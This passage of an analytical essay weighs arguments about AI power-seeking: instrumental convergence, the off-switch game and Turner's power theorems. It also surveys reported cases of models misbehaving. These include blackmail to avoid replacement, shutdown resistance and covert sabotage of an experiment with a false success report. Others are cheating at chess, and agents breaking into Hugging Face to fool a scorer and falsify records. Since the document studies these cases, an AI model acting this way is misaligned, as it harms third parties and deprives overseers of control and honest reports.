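An agent's attempts to repair its inconsistent preferences can also go wrong. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and ranks oranges level with bananas. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent, so it decides to value them equally, but this leaves the circle of apples, bananas and pears in place. She guesses that most repairs would work better than this one, but nobody knows whether they would.

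Even a perfectly consistent machine need not be dangerous. A machine that hums the same note all day is perfectly consistent, and we can describe it as maximising the amount of humming. A maximiser might also have a goal that it can easily satisfy, or one that concerns only the next five minutes. To predict whether a machine would be dangerous, we would have to know what its score measures, and the theorem doesn't specify that.

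### Consistent errors and random ones

An experiment from 2026 bears on how single-minded current models are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being, in their phrase, a hot mess. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times and picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. If it keeps changing its answer, much of the error is variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error, so 0 means every mistake is consistent and 1 means every mistake is random.

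Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance falls from 5 to 3, total error drops from 10 to 4, but incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function.

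The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

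Model size had a less uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the bowl experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there over many steps.

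Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the randomness, as statistical theory predicts, but did not change the bias. Averaging is less useful for agents, because an action such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. I would be cautious about this, partly because the measure compares separate attempts and doesn't show how organised a model's behaviour is within each one. An agent that disabled its monitoring in one run out of thirty would count as inconsistent, even if it did so competently. The models also date from 2025, and most of the tasks were questions with a known answer or repairs with a test to pass.

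Still, the results count against the idea that a will emerges from intelligence, and against Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that training a machine to succeed will make it want things in a strong and lasting way. Of Carlsmith's premises, they bear mostly on the one about disempowerment. A random failure could easily do a great deal of damage, but to keep power permanently, an AI would have to keep outmanoeuvring the people trying to take it back. A system that behaves differently at each attempt would probably be bad at that.

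The sceptics can't take much comfort from the bias, though, because the tasks had clear right answers, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that in such cases consistent error would come to dominate, because more capable models would make fewer mistakes of every other kind. Companies are also working hard to make agents reliable over long tasks, since customers have no use for an agent that drifts off task. If they succeed, an agent whose training rewarded the wrong thing will pursue it reliably.

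## Do most goals give a reason to resist control?

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with power could still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made this argument about a chess-playing robot. "Without special precautions", he wrote, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to give it these aims, because they follow from the goal of playing chess well if the robot is clever enough to see that they would help.

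Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which begins with this robot, argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves and gather resources. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows that designers might counteract them. In 2012 Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argues that these things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Most of the philosophical criticism is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

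### The robot that fetches coffee

In Stuart Russell's version of the argument, a robot has to fetch coffee and can't do so "if it's dead". Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to the robot and an unfinished one 0. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance somebody switches the robot off before it finishes, and that disabling the switch would subtract 0.02 for the time and effort involved.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish and scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A robot that picks the higher score will disable the switch, even though survival adds to its score only by letting it get the coffee.

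The result is easy to reverse, however. Each row of the table changes one thing about the example:

| Change | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | **0.98** |
| The chance of a shutdown is only 1% | **0.99** | 0.98 |
| Disabling the switch costs 0.15 | **0.90** | 0.85 |
| There is a 20% chance that someone notices and stops the robot for good | **0.90** | 0.78 |
| The designers subtract 0.50 for touching the switch | **0.90** | 0.48 |
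| A shutdown counts as a finished task | **1.00** | 0.98 |

In the original example, the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 2%. A more valuable task lowers that threshold. If the task were worth 100 and the penalty for disabling the switch were still 0.02, a shutdown chance of just over 0.02% would be enough. A robot with a large, long-running project therefore has a stronger reason to protect itself than one with a short errand.

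A designer would be most likely to try the last two changes, but both have problems. A penalty for touching the switch doesn't stop a robot from locking the kitchen door or persuading its owner to wait. If a shutdown counts as success, a robot that finds the coffee hard to get might do better by provoking its owner into switching it off.

The calculation also assumes that the robot has strategic awareness and compares its options by their expected score.

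### The exchange of 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread about Zador and LeCun's article, which had argued that machines lack the drive to dominate that evolution gave our ancestors. In the thread, Russell used a harsher version of the example, in which the robot has a button that switches off the human who might otherwise switch off the robot. Pressing it has no downside, so even the smallest chance of a shutdown makes pressing it part of the best plan. Russell said that this takes no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and that nobody could answer the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

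Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best plan. He argued that attacking people would be risky, because they would retaliate or build protector robots to stop other robots from killing. In terms of the table, he thought the cost was much higher than Russell allowed. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. He was right, and the argument would have gone better without the killing, because the robot in the table harms nobody and its owner has still lost the ability to stop it.

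LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself. Designers can build safeguards into the objective and add more when something goes wrong, much as societies use education and laws to guide people. If that failed, he said, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win, given similar computing resources. He compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes would be deadly, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

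Russell answered that people put the wrong objective into powerful systems all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because clicks were the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. The example supports both views. Facebook did choose a bad objective, and it could correct the mistake because its ranking software had no way to prevent Facebook from doing so.

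A more capable system might have both the means and a reason to prevent its own correction. If the coffee robot's owner plans to retrain it to fetch tea, the robot can expect to fetch less coffee, so it has much the same reason to prevent retraining as to prevent a shutdown. LeCun's mechanism for adding safeguards therefore needs protection from the system it is supposed to correct. However, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

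Two of LeCun's other assumptions fit today's AI poorly. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had a hint of a design for one, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents now find their own ways around obstacles on real computers. He also expected people to control machines more easily than they control each other, because they could modify a machine's objective directly. But developers can shape the goals of today's models only indirectly, through training.

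Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people can handle misalignment. He considered it reasonable to think that we will be able to, but not certain. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% existential risk. This is a generous reading, since nobody in the thread gave any reason to think the probability was 99.9%.

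### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Russell's proposed remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives that they treat as certainly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple model of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot is considering an action that could help or harm its owner. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Its only aim is to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

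Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner always knows what is good for her, she will allow the action when it is worth 1 and stop it when it is worth −1. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6. The robot now has a reason to keep the switch working, because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good for her.

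A real owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e*, which still beats acting at once if she errs less than 40% of the time. But a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 0.90 from acting at once and 0.95 − *e* from waiting, so it will bypass her if she errs more than 5% of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem more generally. A robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain about what she wants and knows she is irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the model so that the human, whose rationality may be limited, sends messages about her preferences.

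The game shows that a capable machine doesn't have to treat its off switch as an obstacle, which counts against any claim that intelligence alone produces resistance. However, the robot in the game cares only about its owner's good, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that training produces that goal. The robot's uncertainty is also likely to shrink as it learns. That does little harm if what it learns about its owner is true, but if it becomes confident and wrong, it will stop asking her when she most needs to intervene.

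### Counting the outcomes

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout online), then a researcher at Oregon State University, argued in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants in the 2019 exchange should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. The answer depends on the environment and on which objectives the system might plausibly have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, proves a theorem about when seeking power is the best policy.

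Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, and staying on lets an agent choose among three others. Four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore best in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four values are. If staying on let the agent choose among 999 outcomes, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

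Turner and colleagues do this for a large class of environments called Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Suppose some of the options on one path match all the options on another, differing only in which states they involve. Then at least as many shuffles favour the path with more options as the other path. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost can end the game at once, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to those situations therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

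"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it roughly by the best result an agent could get from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If every outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with a single outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can pick the best of two outcomes averages 2/3, and one that can pick the best of three averages 3/4.

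The theorem rests on some strong assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always takes the best available action for its reward. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.
- The number of states is finite, and the agent knows which one it is in.
- The result about shutdown is for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about its next step gains nothing from having more options later.
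- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, as though no goal were more likely than another.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for a designed AI because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also say they do not yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, leads an agent to disempower others. Their conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense goes well beyond what they prove.

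Turner later gave a further reason for caution in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The best policy for a goal need not seek power, because gaining power can be a detour, as a trip to the bank would be for someone who only wants to cross the street. In one small environment, the move that leads to more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the alternative) is the best move for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

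The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the theorem depends on what counts as a separate outcome. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move for ever among different ways of, say, counting sheep. If shutdown in the card example is replaced with nine dreams and the other side has three outcomes, shutdown is best for three quarters of random goals.

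If the theorem is a good guide to how real agents behave, this would be an easy solution to the shutdown problem. One could object that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of outcomes no longer predicts what the agent will do, so the original argument no longer supports its conclusion either.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about an agent by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. He is right that the theorem gives no probability for the behaviour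 of a trained system. To estimate one, we would have to know which goals training tends to produce, and these could be safer or more dangerous than random goals.

### What a random goal would favour

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis without any assumptions about rewards or training. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia, chooses her desires at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone would make some of her choices more likely than others.

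Gallow first separates the two halves of Bostrom's thesis, that certain means would help an agent achieve most goals and that the agent is therefore likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop on the way to upgrade her mind or stockpile resources, because that would delay the delivery. Anyone who replies that these steps would have almost no downside for a superintelligence is assuming something about what Sia wants, since a downside is just something she would rather avoid.

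Gallow does find three biases. Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. His standard for a bias is also low. If Sia has ten acts to choose from, he counts any chance above one in ten that she chooses an act as a bias towards it, so she could have a bias towards an act and still probably not choose it. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

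*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also questions the first half of the thesis, arguing that it depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. But for most practical purposes, a rough idea of what helps achieve a goal is enough.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the gambles it can choose from, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. On his simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose all the same gambles and at least one more. He assumes that the agent maximises expected value, cares about something, and is no more likely to favour one outcome than any other. Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

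This is almost too obvious to need a proof, as Tarsney more or less admits, but it has useful consequences. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, or it can do something else. With a little idealisation, survival therefore gives at least as much power as destruction. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it. If some resource, such as money or computing power, improves an agent's prospects whatever it wants, almost any agent of this kind will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney's conclusions about survival and resources are more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's, largely because Tarsney compares positions in which one gives the agent everything the other does, whereas Gallow lets the pursuit of power have drawbacks.

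Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which can make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that has four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose A, because A is certain to prevent that outcome while B leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will choose B, because B gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, nobody can rank A and B by power in a way that predicts its choice.

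This limits how much anyone can predict from instrumental convergence alone. But Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, or something close to it. Being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goals. Most agents of the kind he describes would be tempted to seek that power, unless they already had good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world like the present one, with many powerful actors who can resist, even the strongest agent has no good chance of that much power. Seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things the agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

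### Some power, or all of it

An agent can have a reason to gain some power without having a reason to take all of it. This is Thorstad's central criticism of Carlsmith's argument and others like it. He expects to be paid every month and accepts that more money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks most would find the idea rather unappealing. To support a prediction of catastrophe, someone would have to show that a wide range of AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and would be willing to do so.

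The coffee robot's arithmetic can show when that might happen. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of finishing its task if it cooperates with people. Taking control of everything could add at most 5 percentage points. If the attempt has an 80% chance of success and failure means losing everything, the agent does better to cooperate. But suppose its goal is one people would never knowingly allow, so cooperating gives it only a 5% chance. The same attempt is then far better than cooperating, and even one with a 10% chance of success would be better.

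Instrumental convergence explains why the second agent would want power, but not why anyone should expect to build such an agent. The risk depends on how far training can go wrong and how well people could resist. Thorstad thinks the known failures of training are far less severe than the argument requires. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a possibility Russell had raised, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

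That is decent evidence that such a model understands the request better than Russell's imagined machine does. But the model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with tools and a difficult task. The model also gives up nothing by answering in a chat, whereas the robot in the coffee example has to give up part of its score to leave the switch alone.

Tarsney also points out that gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly a contest, and an agent that seeks it will also tend to weaken others.

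An AI agent could also have a direct aversion to seeking power, as most people have to robbing banks. Tarsney points out that such an aversion could outweigh any instrumental reason, so no goal would be certain to lead to power-seeking. Developers can try to instill the aversion through training, which would be the kind of special precaution that Omohundro said the chess robot would need. An agent with only a partial aversion might refuse to attack anyone but still disable a switch that would stop it from finishing a job. It would have taken very little power, but its owner would need another way to stop it.

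## Have AI systems acted against instructions?

AI systems have acted against instructions in staged tests and, in 2026, in attacks on real companies. How much these cases support the argument about loss of control depends on why the systems disobeyed. A model may disobey an instruction it understands, or it may misread what people want, particularly when two instructions conflict. The test may have given it no acceptable way to succeed. Or training may have taught it to pursue a high score by unauthorised means. Clearer wording can fix a misreading, but it won't help much with a model that understands a rule and breaks it.

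### The blackmail tests

While testing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model would blackmail a fictional supervisor to prevent its shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025).

In the main version, the model plays Alex, an AI that monitors email for an invented company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will replace it later that day with a system that has the opposite aims. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair, but nobody tells the model to threaten anyone.

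Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models blackmailed him much less often, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the standard prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because Anthropic wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic says models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, and it knew of no similar case in real use at the time.

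Anthropic also varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal. No model misbehaved when neither condition was present, but either one alone led some models to misbehave.

The runs in which the model faced only a threat of replacement are the hardest to explain by instrumental convergence. The model had no assigned goal in these runs, and its replacement was a better version with the same priorities, so the company's work wouldn't suffer. Either some models tended to protect themselves regardless of their task, or they were continuing the story the way such stories usually go.

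Two other results are evidence against dismissing the whole experiment as a trap. Models often disobeyed instructions not to do such things. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge first whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real. If it had knowingly been playing a role, it should have misbehaved more when it said it was in a test, although what it said could also have been part of the role.

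### Refusing to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested shutdown more directly. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

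Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising. The models had instructions to finish a task and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

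Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines the same set-up through the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. The model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main job. It stopped resisting once the prompt made complying with shutdown the top priority.

Thorstad reports that the DeepMind researchers also clarified the request in other ways. Three leading models stopped resisting completely when told how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when told the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out. This is good evidence against a survival instinct, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more on learning it would be destroyed. It is also in some tension with the blackmail tests, where news of a replacement was part of what led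 the models to blackmail.

Most of the models seem to have misread conflicting instructions in the shutdown tests. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the coffee robot's only goal was also to finish its task. But the robot would keep disabling its switch however clearly its owner asked it not to, whereas most of these models stopped resisting when the request was clear. Grok 4 is the exception. Still, a user who has told a system to allow its own shutdown shouldn't have to add that this takes priority over the maths problems.

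Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing strong conclusions. Nothing harmful depended on whether the models shut down, the evidence came from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed much of it. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes the inference that a future system would resist while causing a catastrophe. The results don't support that inference, but his third reason is weaker than the others. If one of several developers releases a system that resists shutdown, it is only partly reassuring that the other developers' systems behave well.

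### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and reviewed them systematically. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it and that much of the signing was a repetitive demand for food, after which funding for the field collapsed.

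Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticize research on whether AI models scheme against people. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often work without hypotheses or control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires.

Their best example of an anecdote is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it usually leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't use the web.

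They are also sceptical of the shutdown tests. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down may waver between the two instructions, just as a model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it learns that another is better. Nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. DeepMind's result supports this comparison.

Their criticism of the blackmail tests is only partly right. The scenario did push the models towards blackmail, and it shows little about how common blackmail would be. But Anthropic did use a control condition, and threatening to expose someone's affair is more than wavering between two orders. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being likely to hurt anyone after the show. However, an agent with a working email account sends real email even when it is playing a part.

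Even these critics accept some of the evidence. In one study, researchers asked models to beat the chess program Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues think it's fair to say it often cheated. They object to the study's definition of a hack, which could include an unexpected move by a model that was simply bad at chess. The model had access to the board and a target it couldn't reach honestly, and its cheating had nothing to do with survival.

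### Staged tests on the models of 2026

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) looked for new situations in which recent models would misbehave.

In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to remove the parts of another model that are associated with introspection. The agent has objected that this would leave the other model unable to say that it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it would do nothing. The model then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions before release.

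Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7, but all three told the team. Telling the team matters for control because people can reverse a change they know about.

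Here the models correctly interpreted the decision as final and overrode it anyway. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, far more often than any model from another company. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test made little obvious difference, though the numbers are small.

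The motive in this scenario was concern for another model. Researchers at the University of California have found something similar, which they call "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) reported in April that models in their experiments acted to keep other models running, and did so more when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others. That would be a more appealing motive than self-interest, but an operator could still be unable to switch off one AI because another intervened.

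Disobedience can also be well meant. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it helped him, including by removing the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it detected the concealment and passed the facts to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Many people would prefer this to helping him hide the payment.

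### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

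In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent with a large budget for its task gave hundreds of assignments to others. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and by the next morning they had reached private records. Many then stopped at the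 same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The agents mostly didn't need Hugging Face to find their flags, because they had already found them by a shortcut. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

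Wijk and colleagues had an AI model go through the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
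| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the scorer was the main reason. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the overall results agree with what they found in the messages.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so misread instructions can't explain it. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this social engineering. Much more often, agents reasoned like the one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

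There is also little sign of a survival instinct. Agents repeatedly gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, sometimes under pressure. One agent received a message telling it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with plenty of its budget left decided that its own prospects were poor and that sacrificing them was rational. The agents did seek access, credentials and freedom of action well beyond what OpenAI intended, which is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, but they showed nothing resembling a wish to live or to rule.

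The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and they very rarely discussed hiding from people. That is somewhat reassuring, although people have to rely on the same records.

The investigation has limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

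### How much of the argument it supports

The attack supports only one of the scenario's five claims, that AI systems will refuse orders. The agents broke the limits on their task because they were trying to pass it. They had no weapons, and nothing in their reasoning suggests that they wanted to harm or govern anyone. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report on the break-in. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

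The attack gives more support to Carlsmith's difficulty premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that broke into other companies, but the company was rewarding habits that led to it. Ngo and colleagues described this process, and in this case it led to an attack on a real company.

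The incident gives little support to the premises about damage and disempowerment. The agents obtained limited private data, which is far short of a trillion dollars of harm, and people regained control, though not especially quickly. From 13 to 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to part of them before an alert exposed the activity.

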